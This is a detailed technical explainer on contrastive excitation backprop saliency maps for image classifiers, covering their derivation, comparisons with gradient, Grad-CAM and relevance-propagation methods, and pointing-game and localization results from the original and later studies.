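We can measure how much has cancelled by adding up the positive values in the signal. In the layer below the output, the sum is 1 if the class and its dual both have active inputs. At the two locations, it is 0.75. The sum cannot grow on the way down, because each lower layer only divides up the values it receives and adds those that reach the same neuron. In a deep network, the class and dual signals can cancel at many layers, so the difference that remains at the bottom may be very small. Rescaling the map for display would then magnify that difference.

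The subtraction also leaves some shared evidence in place. Neuron $h_1$ has a weight of 1 to both "zebra" and "elephant", so it doesn't help distinguish them. It still keeps its full 0.5 in the signal for "zebra", and half of that ends up at the zebra's location. Bargal and Zunino, in a survey of work they contributed to, describe contrastive maps as showing evidence unique to the selected class. That description is wrong for $h_1$, because the dual unit is built from the "zebra" output's weights and doesn't involve the "elephant" output.

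### Why some positive part usually remains

The class distribution and the dual distribution each add up to one, so their difference adds up to zero. Each lower layer passes on everything it receives, so the total stays at zero. A map with any negative values must therefore also have positive ones. Truncating the negative values leaves nothing only when the class map and the dual map are identical.

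The example network without its elephant is such a case. With zero activation at R, the hidden activations are 1, 2 and 0. The elephant output's only positive input comes from $h_1$, and its dual's comes from $h_2$. Both neurons pass all their probability to L, the zebra's location, so both maps are $(1,\,0)$ and the contrastive map is blank. The plain "elephant" map highlighted the zebra at full strength, so subtracting the dual's map removes a misleading result.

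A blank map does not necessarily mean that the class is absent, though. L is the only active location in that image, so any class with active inputs of both signs would get a blank map, even if its score were high. "Zebra" gets a non-blank map only because $h_3$ is inactive, which leaves the dual of "zebra" with no active input. The dual map is therefore empty, and the contrastive map is the same as the plain map, $(1,\,0)$.

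Zhang and colleagues state that a positive part always remains unless the two maps are identical. This holds when both maps add up to one, because their difference then sums to zero, but under the paper's rule for dead ends a map can add up to less than one. If a class output has active inhibitory inputs but no active excitatory ones, its plain map is empty while its dual map adds up to one. The difference then has no positive values, so truncation removes all of it.

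Probability can also disappear further down the network. In the variant with a fourth hidden neuron, which a large bias keeps active without any excitatory input, the plain "zebra" map is $(0.375,\,0.125)$ and the dual map is still $(0,\,1)$. The difference is $(0.375,\,-0.875)$, which sums to −0.5. The zebra's location still has a positive value here, but if more probability were lost, a map could have no positive values.

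### A rescaled class activation map

In a network that ends in global average pooling, the contrastive map at the last convolutional layer has a simple relation to the class activation map of Zhou and colleagues, $M_c(x,y)=\sum_kw^c_kA^k_{xy}$. We can split that map by the sign of the weights:

$$M_c=M_c^+-M_c^-,\qquad M_c^{\pm}(x,y)=\sum_k (w^c_k)^{\pm}A^k_{xy}$$

Excitation backprop takes two steps to get from the class output to position $(x,y)$. It first chooses a pooled value $F_k$, the average of feature map $k$, with a probability proportional to $(w^c_k)^+F_k$. It then chooses a position in that feature map with a probability proportional to the activation there. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

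$$\frac{(w^c_k)^+F_k}{\sum_m(w^c_m)^+F_m}\cdot\frac{A^k_{xy}}{\sum_{x',y'}A^k_{x'y'}}=\frac{(w^c_k)^+A^k_{xy}}{\sum_{x',y'}M_c^+(x',y')}$$

because $F_k$ is the sum of feature map $k$ divided by the number of positions, and that number cancels. Adding over the feature maps gives $M_c^+$ divided by its own total. The dual unit gives $M_c^-$ divided by its total in the same way, so before truncation

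$$\text{c-MWP}(x,y)=\frac{M_c^+(x,y)}{\sum M_c^+}-\frac{M_c^-(x,y)}{\sum M_c^-}$$

The contrastive map is therefore the class activation map with the contributions through positive weights and those through negative weights scaled separately, so that each set adds up to one. Both kinds of contribution can be present at the same position.

The scaling can move the highest point. Suppose one position has a positive part of 6 and a negative part of 2, and another has 4 and 0.5. The class activation map gives them values of 4 and 3.5, so its peak is at the first position. The contrastive map divides the positive parts by their total of 10 and the negative parts by their total of 2.5. The values become $0.6-0.8=-0.2$ and $0.4-0.2=0.2$, so the peak moves to the second position.

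When the evidence for a class outweighs the evidence against it, the scaling gives the negative part more influence on the contrastive map than it has on the score. In the example, its influence relative to the positive part is four times what it is in the score. This can help find a place that supports one class and no other. The map is harder to defend as an account of the score, because multiplying all of a class's negative weights by 0.01 would change the score but not the map.

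### Does the gain come from contrast or from normalisation?

Zhang and colleagues used GoogLeNet to test the parts of the method on a difficult subset of VOC07, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. In each image of the subset, objects of the named class cover less than a quarter of the area and at least one other class is present. The scores are percentages of hits in the pointing game, averaged over classes.

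| Method | Without contrast | With contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation backprop | 60.4 | 72.3 |
| Excitation backprop, no normalisation | – | 41.6 |
| Excitation backprop, normalisation only at the end | – | 58.1 |
| Gradient magnitude | 61.4 | zero map |
| Class activation mapping | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Deconvolution | 49.4 | 67.7 |

Contrast adds about 12 points to the full method's score. Without normalisation, it does no better than always pointing at the centre of the image, which scores 42.6.

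The variant without normalisation leaves out the factor $Z_i$, so a neuron passes on its own value multiplied by its total excitatory input. Two neurons with values of 0.5 and total inputs of 2 and 20 would pass on 1 and 10. The multiplication repeats at every layer, so neurons with large inputs soon dominate the map, whatever the class.

The 58.1 comes from computing the class map and the dual map separately without $Z_i$, then scaling each to sum to one before subtracting. This makes the two maps comparable in size, but scaling a whole map by one factor can't restore the balance between the neurons inside it. The two neurons above would still supply 9 and 91 percent of the total instead of half each. The result is slightly worse than excitation backprop without contrast. So the 72.3 depends on normalising at every layer, as the random walk requires.

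**Gradients and class activation maps.** Negating the output weights reverses the sign of every derivative. Gradient saliency discards the sign, so the class and its dual have identical maps, and subtracting one from the other gives zero everywhere. In the example network, the derivatives of the zebra score are 3 at L and −1.5 at R, and those of its dual are −3 and 1.5, so both maps are $(3,\,1.5)$.

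A class activation map keeps both positive and negative values, so its dual map is $-M_c$. Subtracting the dual map gives $M_c-(-M_c)=2M_c$, which peaks in the same place, so the score stays at 61.9.

With **deconvolution**, the dual map contains new information because the method sets negative backward signals to zero at each ReLU. Starting from "zebra", the signal at the hidden neurons is $(1,2,-1)$, which becomes $(1,2,0)$. Starting from the dual, $(0,0,1)$ remains. Passing these signals down to L and R and taking absolute values gives $(2.5,\,0.5)$ for the class and $(0.5,\,1)$ for the dual. Scaling each map to sum to one and subtracting the dual from the class map gives about $(0.5,\,-0.5)$.

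Deconvolution gained 18 points from contrast, more than excitation backprop did. Contrastive deconvolution needs two complete backward passes because its ReLUs make the backward signal nonlinear, so the difference can't be sent down from the top.

The pattern suggests that contrast helps by restoring some of the negative signals that excitation backprop and deconvolution discard. The dual unit restores the ones that come from the class's own output weights. Methods that already carry those signals, with or without their signs, gain nothing from contrast. Negative weights in earlier layers are still ignored. For example, neuron $h_2$ has a weight of −0.5 from the elephant's location, and neither the class map nor the dual map uses this weight.

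### Contrasting a class with the other classes

We could also contrast a class with the others the classifier might have chosen, instead of reversing the class's weights. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) tried both options with layer-wise relevance propagation in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They used the $z^+$ rule above the first convolutional layer, ignored biases and passed relevance only to the largest input in each max-pooling window, so their method closely resembles excitation backprop continued to the pixels.

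Their contrastive relevance propagation starts from the class score $S_c$, subtracts a dual map that starts from the same amount, and sets negative values to zero. Relevance propagation preserves totals, so the difference again adds up to zero before truncation. The version called CLRP2 reverses the output weights, as Zhang and colleagues did. CLRP1 instead divides the score equally among the other $N-1$ classes, which gives the outputs these starting values:

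$$R_n=\begin{cases}S_c & n=c\\[2pt] -\dfrac{S_c}{N-1} & n\neq c\end{cases}$$

In the example network, "elephant" is the only other class. If we divide everything by the score of 3 for comparison, the hidden neurons get $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)-(0.5,\,0,\,0.5)=(0,\,0.5,\,-0.5)$. Neuron $h_1$ now gets zero, which did not happen with the sign-reversed unit. The locations get $(0.5,\,-0.5)$. The documentation of Facebook's code describes a contrast between a class and all the others, which fits CLRP1, but the code reverses the weights.

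The more suitable contrast depends partly on the classifier's output. Some classifiers make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, with a probability of $\sigma(S_c)=1/(1+e^{-S_c})$. The probability of "no" is then $\sigma(-S_c)$, so negating the weights and the bias gives exactly the right unit for "not this class". For their localization tests, Zhang and colleagues trained the output layer with a multi-label loss, which normally means this kind of output.

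A softmax classifier's predictions depend only on the differences between class scores. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, point out that we can therefore add the same amount to a feature's weight for every class without changing any prediction, although an explanation of a single class's score will change. The sign-reversed unit has this weakness. Suppose we subtract 2 from both of $h_1$'s output weights, making them −1. The zebra and elephant scores both fall from 3 to −1, and the softmax probabilities stay at one half. But $h_1$ switches from evidence for "zebra" to evidence against it, and its value in the contrastive signal changes from 0.5 to about −0.67. Under CLRP1, its value is zero before and after the change.

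Gu and colleagues compared their two versions on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They kept the strongest part of each map and counted a hit if it lay inside the box around the object. Both did consistently better than ordinary relevance propagation, and they were about equally accurate on VGG16.

They also covered a 9 by 9 pixel patch at the highest point of each map and measured how far the class score fell. On AlexNet, the average drop was 0.162 for ordinary relevance propagation, 0.209 for CLRP1 and 0.203 for CLRP2. The gain was much smaller on VGG16, where ordinary relevance propagation scored 0.371, CLRP1 0.384 and CLRP2 0.391. Guided backprop had the largest drop on VGG16, 0.448, although its maps hardly depend on the class. So the test can show that a patch matters to the score, but a large drop doesn't require a class-specific map.

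Sign reversal has the practical advantage of working for any neuron with incoming weights. Gu and colleagues used it on eight neurons in VGG16's first fully connected layer, for a photograph the network classified as a toyshop. Ordinary relevance propagation gave nearly the same map for all eight, while CLRP2 picked out a lion for one, a gorilla for another and a panda for a third. When they covered the patch CLRP2 had found for a neuron, that neuron often had the largest drop in activation. They didn't use CLRP1 here because the other neurons in the layer don't together represent the opposite of the chosen one.

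CLRP1 splits its penalty equally among the other classes, so it penalises even the features of classes with very low predicted probability. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives an example of a small network in which the penalties from two other classes reduce a relevant neuron to zero and the relevance ends up at the wrong input. Its method instead starts from the derivatives of the target class's softmax probability, which penalise each other class in proportion to that class's probability.

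Wang and Wang arrive at the same proportions. They subtract a weighted average of the maps for the other classes, where class $s$ has the weight

$$\alpha_s=\frac{e^{S_s}}{\sum_{k\neq c}e^{S_k}}$$

and they prove that for gradient methods this amounts to explaining the softmax probability instead of the score. In one of their images, from a collection of 200 bird species, a classifier gave the correct species, black-footed albatross, a probability of 0.221 and northern fulmar 0.731. An equal split would give the fulmar a weight of 1/199 in the contrast. Their formula gives it $0.731/(1-0.221)$, or about 0.94.

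They then blurred the pixels with negative values in the albatross map, which should raise the albatross probability if those pixels are evidence against that class. The probability fell to 0.013 with ordinary Grad-CAM (before its final ReLU) but rose to 0.835 with the weighted contrast. *Reproducibility review of “Why Not Other Classes?”* (2025) summarises the broader results: changing the pixels that weighted contrast highlights has more effect on the classifier's accuracy, while the original methods are better at finding pixels that affect the raw score.

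## How well did the maps locate classes in the original experiments?

In the experiments Zhang and colleagues published in 2016, contrastive maps were best at pointing to one object in a crowded photograph, while plain maps were better for drawing a box around a large object. Plain maps did about as well as gradient saliency at pointing, so the improvement on that test came from the contrast.

### The rules of the pointing game

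In the pointing game, each method is given an image and the name of a class that appears in it, and makes a map for that class. The experimenters check only the map's highest point, which counts as a hit if it falls on any labelled object of the class and a miss otherwise. The final score is the mean of the accuracies for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. For example, a method that hit 900 of 1,000 people and 5 of 10 sheep would score 70 percent, even though it hit about 90 percent of all its targets.

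The experimenters supply the true class, so the classifier doesn't have to name the object. The game also doesn't test whether a map covers the whole object. A map can spread over half the image and still score a hit if its peak is in the right place.

Zhang and colleagues extended every labelled region by 15 pixels to make the test fairer to coarse maps. Class activation maps had only 7 cells along the shorter side of the image, so each cell spanned about 32 of that side's 224 pixels. The margin makes small targets much easier to hit, because a box of 20 by 20 pixels becomes 50 by 50, more than six times the area.

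Zhang and colleagues used images from the VOC07 test set and the COCO validation set. VOC07 has 4,952 photographs with a box around each object. COCO has 40,137, many of them crowded scenes, with 80 classes and an outline of each object. Pointing is trivial when one object fills the picture, so they also reported scores for a difficult subset of each set, chosen to have small objects beside other classes.

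The researchers used three networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, CNN-S (an improved version of AlexNet), VGG16 and GoogLeNet, and retrained only the output layer for each image collection. They used held-out images to choose the layer for the excitation backprop maps, which was the fifth convolutional layer in CNN-S. They computed the gradient and deconvolution maps at the pixel level, and a slight blur improved the scores of these maps a little.

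### Plain maps tie with the gradient

The table gives the percentage of hits, first for all images and then for the difficult subset. The first column of scores is for a baseline that always points at the centre of the image.

| Images and network | Image centre | Gradient saliency | Deconvolution | Relevance propagation | Class activation mapping | MWP | c-MWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
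| VOC07, CNN-S | 69.5 / 42.6 | 78.6 / 59.8 | 73.1 / 45.9 | 68.1 / 41.3 | – | 73.7 / 52.9 | 78.7 / 61.7 |
| VOC07, VGG16 | 69.5 / 42.6 | 76.0 / 56.8 | 75.5 / 52.8 | – | – | 76.9 / 55.1 | 80.0 / 66.8 |
| VOC07, GoogLeNet | 69.5 / 42.6 | 79.3 / 61.4 | 74.3 / 49.4 | 72.8 / 50.2 | 80.8 / 61.9 | 79.3 / 60.4 | 85.1 / 72.3 |
| COCO, CNN-S | 27.7 / 19.4 | 38.7 / 30.1 | 36.4 / 28.4 | 32.5 / 24.0 | – | 35.0 / 27.7 | 43.0 / 37.0 |
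| COCO, VGG16 | 27.7 / 19.4 | 37.1 / 30.7 | 38.6 / 30.8 | – | – | 39.5 / 32.5 | 49.6 / 44.2 |
| COCO, GoogLeNet | 27.7 / 19.4 | 42.6 / 36.3 | 35.7 / 27.9 | 40.2 / 32.7 | 41.6 / 35.0 | 43.6 / 37.1 | 53.8 / 48.3 |

Always pointing to the centre of the image hits 69.5 percent of the VOC07 targets, because people tend to put their subject in the middle of a photograph. A score of 79.3 percent on all the VOC07 images is only 9.8 points above that baseline. Scores can differ more between methods on the difficult subset and on COCO.

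Newer tests with boxes have the same problem. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 images from ImageNet-S and found that a random point landed in the right box about 61 percent of the time. Grad-CAM scored perfectly on one transformer, Swin-B, although only 51 percent of its maps' total value lay within the objects' outlines.

In the 2016 results, plain MWP beats gradient saliency on five of the twelve scores, loses on six and ties on one. With GoogLeNet, the two methods are never more than about a point apart. With CNN-S, plain MWP is clearly worse, trailing by 6.9 points on the difficult VOC07 images. So following only positive connections and making the signal sum to one at each step were not enough to locate objects better than gradient saliency.

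The contrastive map scores highest in every row. Its lead over the gradient is sometimes tiny (78.7 against 78.6 for CNN-S on all VOC07 images), but with GoogLeNet it beats the next best method by more than 10 points on both difficult subsets. On COCO it is best for 69 of the 80 classes and does especially well on small objects such as remote controls, ties and baseball bats.

On VOC07, contrast raises the plain map's score by 3 to 6 points over all images and by 9 to 12 on the difficult ones. We would expect this if subtraction mainly helps when the image contains another class that the plain map might highlight. On COCO, where images often contain several classes, the gain is at least 8 points on both the full set and the difficult images.

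Differences of a point or two are weak evidence that one method locates classes better than another. The results have no error bars, and for the same network and subset, the conference paper by Zhang and colleagues reports 72.3 percent for the full contrastive method in its main comparison but 70.6 percent in its analysis of contrast. The gain from contrast is much larger than that discrepancy.

### What else could have affected the scores?

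For the deconvolution baseline, Zhang and colleagues used an improved version by Springenberg and colleagues, which is almost certainly guided backprop. Its 2016 score of 75.5 percent with VGG16 on VOC07 is close to the 75.9 percent that *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) later reported for guided backprop, and well above the 67.5 percent it reported for ordinary deconvolution.

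Relevance propagation did badly, and with CNN-S on VOC07 it was even worse than pointing at the centre. The difference must come from a choice of rule other than $z^+$, from continuing to the pixels, or from some other detail of the software, because the $z^+$ rule is the same as the excitation backprop rule on ReLU layers. The relevance propagation software ran only on a CPU and could take 30 seconds for one VGG16 map. COCO required about 116,000 maps, or more than 950 hours at that speed, so Zhang and colleagues left VGG16 out of that test. Excitation backprop takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary gradient over the same layers, but it can stop partway down the network.

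Excitation backprop's maps came from inside the network and the gradient's from the pixels, but moving the gradient to a middle layer would not have closed the gap in scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GoogLeNet on the difficult VOC07 images, computing gradient, deconvolution and contrastive maps at layers with 56, 14 and 7 cells along the shorter side. The scores changed little between the pixels and the 14-cell layer.

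At the 7-cell layer, the contrastive map lost only a little accuracy, while the gradient and deconvolution maps became useless. GoogLeNet applies global average pooling after this layer, which makes the derivatives the same at every position, so a map of them has no meaningful peak. Excitation backprop and Grad-CAM avoid this problem because they also use the activations, which vary with position.

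Scores also depend on the classifier. On the difficult VOC07 images, the same contrastive method scored 61.7 percent with CNN-S and 72.3 percent with GoogLeNet. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that a saliency method can do only as well in this game as the classifier behind it. Supplying the true class removes the effect of wrong labels, but the maps still depend on what the classifier's features respond to. Comparisons between methods are therefore safest within one row of the table.

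### Drawing a box around the main object

The order of the methods reverses when the task is to draw a box. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GoogLeNet on the roughly 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each labelled with the class of its dominant object, and again supplied the true class. They kept every place where the map exceeded $\alpha$ times its mean value and drew the tightest box around what remained. For each method, they chose $\alpha$ on held-out images from values between 0 and 10 in steps of 0.5.

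A box was correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, was at least 0.5. If the object's box is 100 by 100 pixels and the map highlights a 60 by 60 region inside it, perhaps an animal's head, the IoU is $3600/10000=0.36$. This counts as an error, though the same map would score a hit in the pointing game.

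| Method | Best $\alpha$ | Localization error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MWP | 1.5 | 38.7 |
| Feedback network | – | 38.8 |
| Gradient saliency | 5.0 | 41.6 |
| Deconvolution | 4.5 | 41.6 |
| Class activation mapping | 1.0 | 48.1 |
| c-MWP | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| Relevance propagation | 1.0 | 57.8 |

Plain MWP had the lowest error, just ahead of Cao and colleagues' feedback network, which needs a modified architecture and 10 to 50 forward and backward passes per map. The contrastive version did far worse than the gradient. Zhang and colleagues explain that its maps usually highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, because the class and its dual compete for the rest.

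The best threshold, $\alpha=0$, supports their explanation. At this threshold, the box encloses every place where the contrastive map is positive. No lower threshold was available because the method had already set all the negative values to zero. This suggests that the boxes were mostly too small, since a higher threshold would have helped if stray patches had made them too large.

Plain MWP's lead over the gradient is less secure because it depends on how the threshold is set. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) got nearly the same errors as the original experiments when they used the original code. When they set the threshold as a fraction of the map's range instead of a multiple of its mean, the two methods were nearly equal, with errors of 46.1 percent for MWP and 46.0 percent for the gradient.

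### Finding the phrases in a caption

The last experiment replaced class names with phrases from captions. It used Flickr30k Entities, in which people linked noun phrases such as "an orange cone" to boxes in the photographs. The task is to find the right box for each phrase, and the test set has 1,000 images with five captions each.

An ImageNet classifier has no outputs for most of these words, so Zhang and colleagues trained a GoogLeNet to predict about 18,000 tags. They collected about 17 million thumbnails from a stock photography website and kept about 6 million after removing near duplicates, images with fewer than five tags, and images with tags in alphabetical order, which were usually of poor quality. The first few tags tended to be the most relevant, so they trained on only the first five for each image, without any bounding boxes.

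To locate a phrase, they made a map for each of its words, skipped the few words without a tag, and averaged the maps. A separate program called MCG proposed 500 segments of the image, and the averaged map ranked them. A segment $R$ with area $A_R$, where the map's values add up to $S_R$, received the score

$$f(R)=\frac{S_R}{A_R^{\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma=0$, the largest segments tend to rank highest because they contain the most of the map. With $\gamma=1$, the score is an average, which favours small segments around a peak. The best value of $\gamma$ for most methods was 0.5. At that value, a segment with a total of 0.6 and an area of 400 scores 0.03, while a segment with a total of 0.3 and an area of 64 scores 0.0375 and ranks higher.

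Recall at 1 is the percentage of phrases for which the top-ranked box is correct, and recall at 5 or 10 is the percentage for which at least one of the top 5 or 10 boxes is correct. In the table, the second number in each pair covers only regions smaller than a quarter of the image.

| Method | Proposals | Recall at 1 | Recall at 5 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG's own ranking | MCG | 10.7 / 7.7 | 30.3 / 22.4 | 40.5 / 30.3 |
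| Gradient saliency | MCG | 24.3 / 7.6 | 49.6 / 32.9 | 59.7 / 45.8 |
| Class activation mapping | MCG | 21.7 / 6.5 | 47.1 / 27.9 | 56.1 / 39.1 |
| MWP | MCG | 28.5 / 15.0 | 52.7 / 39.1 | 61.3 / 49.8 |
| c-MWP | MCG | 26.2 / 21.2 | 54.3 / 43.4 | 62.2 / 51.7 |
| c-MWP | EdgeBoxes | 27.0 / 18.4 | 49.9 / 35.2 | 57.7 / 43.9 |
| Supervised baseline | EdgeBoxes | 25.2 / 21.8 | 50.3 / 41.0 | 58.1 / 47.3 |

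Plain MWP has the best overall recall at 1, but the contrastive version is much better on small regions. The contrastive version must therefore be worse than plain MWP on large regions, as in the ImageNet test.

The overall figures should also be compared with a baseline like the image centre. In *Flickr30k Entities*, Plummer, Wang and colleagues (2015) found that always choosing the largest proposed box gives a recall at 1 of 24 percent. Gradient saliency scored 24.3 percent, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of proposals. It still makes the small regions a more informative test, and there gradient saliency found 7.6 percent and c-MWP found 21.2 percent.

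The supervised baseline, from Plummer and colleagues, used canonical correlation analysis, which learns to place matching phrases and image regions close together, and was trained on Flickr30k's own boxes. For a fair comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran c-MWP on the same proposals, from a program called EdgeBoxes. c-MWP had slightly higher overall recall at 1 (27.0 against 25.2) and slightly lower recall at 5 and 10. The supervised method did better on small regions throughout. Zhang and colleagues use the word "competitive", which is fair for the overall scores but generous for small regions.

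The results also differed by type of phrase. With five attempts, c-MWP found 65.1 percent of animals against 57.0 for the supervised method, and 58.6 percent of musical instruments against 50.6. It did worse than the supervised method on clothing, at 35.0 percent against 43.7, and on body parts. Animals, vehicles and instruments are the rarest types in Flickr30k, and Zhang and colleagues take the results on these types as evidence that supervised methods are limited by a shortage of annotated examples. That is plausible, though the tag classifier also learned from a different and much larger set of photographs.

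They also reported average precision, which depends on the ranking of both right and wrong boxes. Averaged over phrase types, the score with MCG proposals was 15.2 for c-MWP, 11.8 for MWP and 10.3 for the best of the other saliency methods. Plummer and colleagues later dropped this measure as too unreliable because many valid regions in Flickr30k have no box, so a method can lose points for finding, for example, a sleeve that no caption mentions.

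In a later version of their paper, Plummer and colleagues raised the supervised baseline's recall at 1 to 30.8 percent by retuning it and using more proposals, and to 50.9 percent after adding an object detector and cues from size and colour. Ranking proposals also limits recall, because 100 EdgeBoxes proposals include a correct box for only 76.9 percent of phrases, according to *Learning Deep Structure-Preserving Image-Text Embeddings* (2015). A general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, now comes close to that limit with a single answer and no further training. Ma (2026) measured its result at 74.9 percent in *Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve*.

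### Faucets, ski poles and spoons

Zhang and colleagues attribute some typical failures in the pointing game to objects that often appear together. Besides the "sink" map that highlights a faucet, they show a "skis" map that highlights the ski poles.

Such mistakes are easy to make because the classifiers learned from labels for whole images. If most photographs of sinks also show a faucet, features that respond to faucets help to predict "sink". COCO has no class for faucets or ski poles, so the classifier was never trained to tell them apart from sinks and skis. The contrastive version can't correct this. A faucet feature with a positive weight to "sink" excites the class output and not its dual, so the subtraction at the top leaves it in place.

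*Ablation Path Saliency* suggests that maps that point outside the object could be the most informative, since they can reveal that a classifier relies on something unexpected. The pointing game gives the same zero to a map that correctly shows the classifier relied on something outside the object, such as a faucet, and to a map that is wrong. Zhang and colleagues give examples but no count, so we don't know how many of the misses are of each kind.

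Covering the suspect object can distinguish between the two. Fong and Vedaldi tried this on a picture that a GoogLeNet had to recognise as "chocolate sauce". Their own method, which searches for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class score, had highlighted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar did. They also looked through ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce, which seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

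## Does the advantage over gradient saliency hold up in later tests?

Other groups that repeated the pointing game on the same images and networks got nearly the same scores as Zhang and colleagues, and contrastive maps again beat gradient saliency. But these groups computed the gradient at the pixels, as Zhang and colleagues had in 2016. When Rebuffi and colleagues used the best layer for each method, the contrastive map kept a clear lead over gradient saliency on one network but lost it on another. Multiplying the gradient by the activations, which needs only an ordinary backward pass, did about as well as the contrastive map on the first network and better on the second.

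### Repeating the pointing game

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) includes a pointing game on about 20,000 COCO images with GoogLeNet. The gradient here is taken at the pixels. The occlusion method is like Zeiler and Fergus's, but it blurs the image with a soft-edged disc instead of covering part of it with a grey square. The table gives the percentage of hits.

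| Method | All images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 27.9 | 17.9 |
| Guided backprop | 32.7 | 26.2 |
| Gradient saliency | 36.4 | 28.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.1 | 30.6 |
| MWP | 41.8 | 32.7 |
| Occlusion with a blurred disc | 45.4 | 37.5 |
| c-MWP | 51.0 | 42.0 |

The contrastive map beats the gradient by a wide margin, but most of the scores are lower than in 2016, when c-MWP scored 53.8 and 48.3 percent and the gradient scored 42.6 and 36.3 percent. In *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, Fong and Vedaldi traced the difference to image size. They had resized every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, and when they ran the original code on the resized images, it gave the same results as their own.

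The change lowered the gradient's score more than excitation backprop's. Plain MWP's lead over the gradient on the full COCO set grew from one point to five. However, the gradient's two figures, 36.40 and 28.21, are identical to those the supplement gives for one setting of Fong and Vedaldi's own method, so one of the pairs may be a copying error.

They also tried another threshold in the ImageNet box test, drawing the box around the brightest part of the map that holds a fixed share of the map's total. Plain MWP had an error of 38.7 percent and the gradient 43.9 percent, a larger lead for MWP than with either of the other two thresholds.

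Fong and colleagues ran a larger re-test in 2019, using VGG16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections. They took the trained networks from Zhang and colleagues and rewrote the methods in a new library, TorchRay. Each cell gives the score for all images, followed by the score for the difficult subset.

| Images and network | Gradient saliency | MWP | c-MWP | Grad-CAM | RISE | Extremal perturbations |
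|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07, VGG16 | 76.3 / 56.9 | 77.1 / 56.6 | 79.9 / 66.5 | 86.6 / 74.0 | 86.9 / 75.1 | 88.0 / 76.1 |
| VOC07, ResNet-50 | 72.3 / 56.8 | 84.4 / 70.8 | 90.7 / 82.1 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 86.4 / 78.8 | 88.9 / 78.7 |
| COCO, VGG16 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 39.8 / 32.8 | 49.7 / 44.3 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 50.8 / 45.3 | 51.5 / 45.9 |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 35.0 / 29.4 | 49.6 / 43.9 | 58.5 / 53.6 | 57.3 / 52.3 | 54.7 / 50.0 | 56.5 / 51.5 |

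The VGG16 scores for c-MWP and the gradient are all within a point of those from 2016. This is good evidence that the original calculations were right, but it doesn't show whether newly trained networks would give the same result. On ResNet-50, the contrastive map scores 18 points higher than the gradient on all VOC07 images and 25 points higher on the difficult ones.

The last two columns show methods that alter the image and measure how the class score changes. RISE masks the image with many random patterns and weights each pattern by its effect on the score. Extremal perturbations, which Fong and colleagues introduced in the same paper, are regions of a fixed area chosen to keep the class score as high as possible when the rest of the image is blurred. Both methods beat c-MWP on VGG16. Grad-CAM also beats it, by about 7 points on VOC07.

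The ranking of c-MWP and Grad-CAM therefore depends on the network. The contrastive map was about ten points ahead on GoogLeNet in 2017, but the two are nearly level on ResNet-50, and Grad-CAM scores higher on VGG16. Part of the GoogLeNet gap may come from resolution, since Fong and Vedaldi took the contrastive map from an early pooling layer and the Grad-CAM map from the last, much coarser layer. Resolution probably doesn't explain all of it, because in 2016 the contrastive map lost little accuracy when taken from GoogLeNet's coarsest layer.

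### Giving every method its best layer

Gradients, like MWP maps, can be computed at any layer. In the tests above, the excitation backprop maps came from inside the network, but the gradient saliency maps did not. Rebuffi and colleagues removed this difference by computing every method at several layers and reporting each one's best score.

The table shows their results on VOC07, again for all and difficult images, with the layers from their supplement. VGG16 has five blocks of convolutional layers and ResNet-50 has four main ones, numbered from the image toward the output. Where two numbers appear, the best layer differed for the difficult images. Always pointing at the centre scores 69.6 percent on all images and 42.4 percent on difficult ones.

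| Method | VGG16 | Best block | ResNet-50 | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, maximum over channels | 86.6 / 66.4 | 5 / 4 | 83.9 / 70.3 | 2 |
| Gradient, sum over channels | 76.8 / 57.9 | 2 | 80.0 / 62.9 | 2 |
| Guided backprop | 75.8 / 53.0 | pixels | 82.3 / 67.9 | 3 |
| MWP | 77.5 / 57.8 | 5 | 84.5 / 71.5 | 4 |
| c-MWP | 82.1 / 67.0 | 5 | 90.7 / 82.2 | 3 / 4 |
| Gradient times activation | 86.4 / 74.5 | 5 | 90.2 / 81.9 | 4 |
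| Grad-CAM | 86.6 / 74.0 | 5 | 90.3 / 82.3 | 4 |

On ResNet-50, the contrastive map still beats the gradient, by 7 points on all images and 12 on the difficult ones. On VGG16, it trails by 4.5 points on all images and leads by only 0.6 on the difficult ones. Plain MWP does worse. Its 12-to-14-point lead over the pixel gradient on ResNet-50 shrinks to about one point, and on VGG16 it now trails by 9.

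Nearly all of this change comes from the gradient's higher scores. Taking the gradient at a layer inside the network adds about 10 points on VGG16 and 12 to 13 on ResNet-50, compared with the 2019 scores for the gradient at the pixels. Choosing the best layer raised c-MWP by at most about 2 points. The comparison across the two papers is reasonable because both used TorchRay, and their ResNet-50 scores for c-MWP and Grad-CAM agree to within 0.1.

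In the 2016 layer test, which used GoogLeNet, the gradient's score hardly changed between the pixels and a middle layer. Later results show that this finding doesn't carry over to VGG16 or ResNet-50, which limits what we can conclude from the test. Neither set of experiments explains why the networks differ.

Smoothing may explain the improvement. A pixel gradient is speckled, so a single bright pixel in the background can be the highest point. A value at a deeper layer depends on a larger patch of the image, and enlarging a coarse map smooths it further. This helps in the pointing game because the score doesn't depend on the map's detail.

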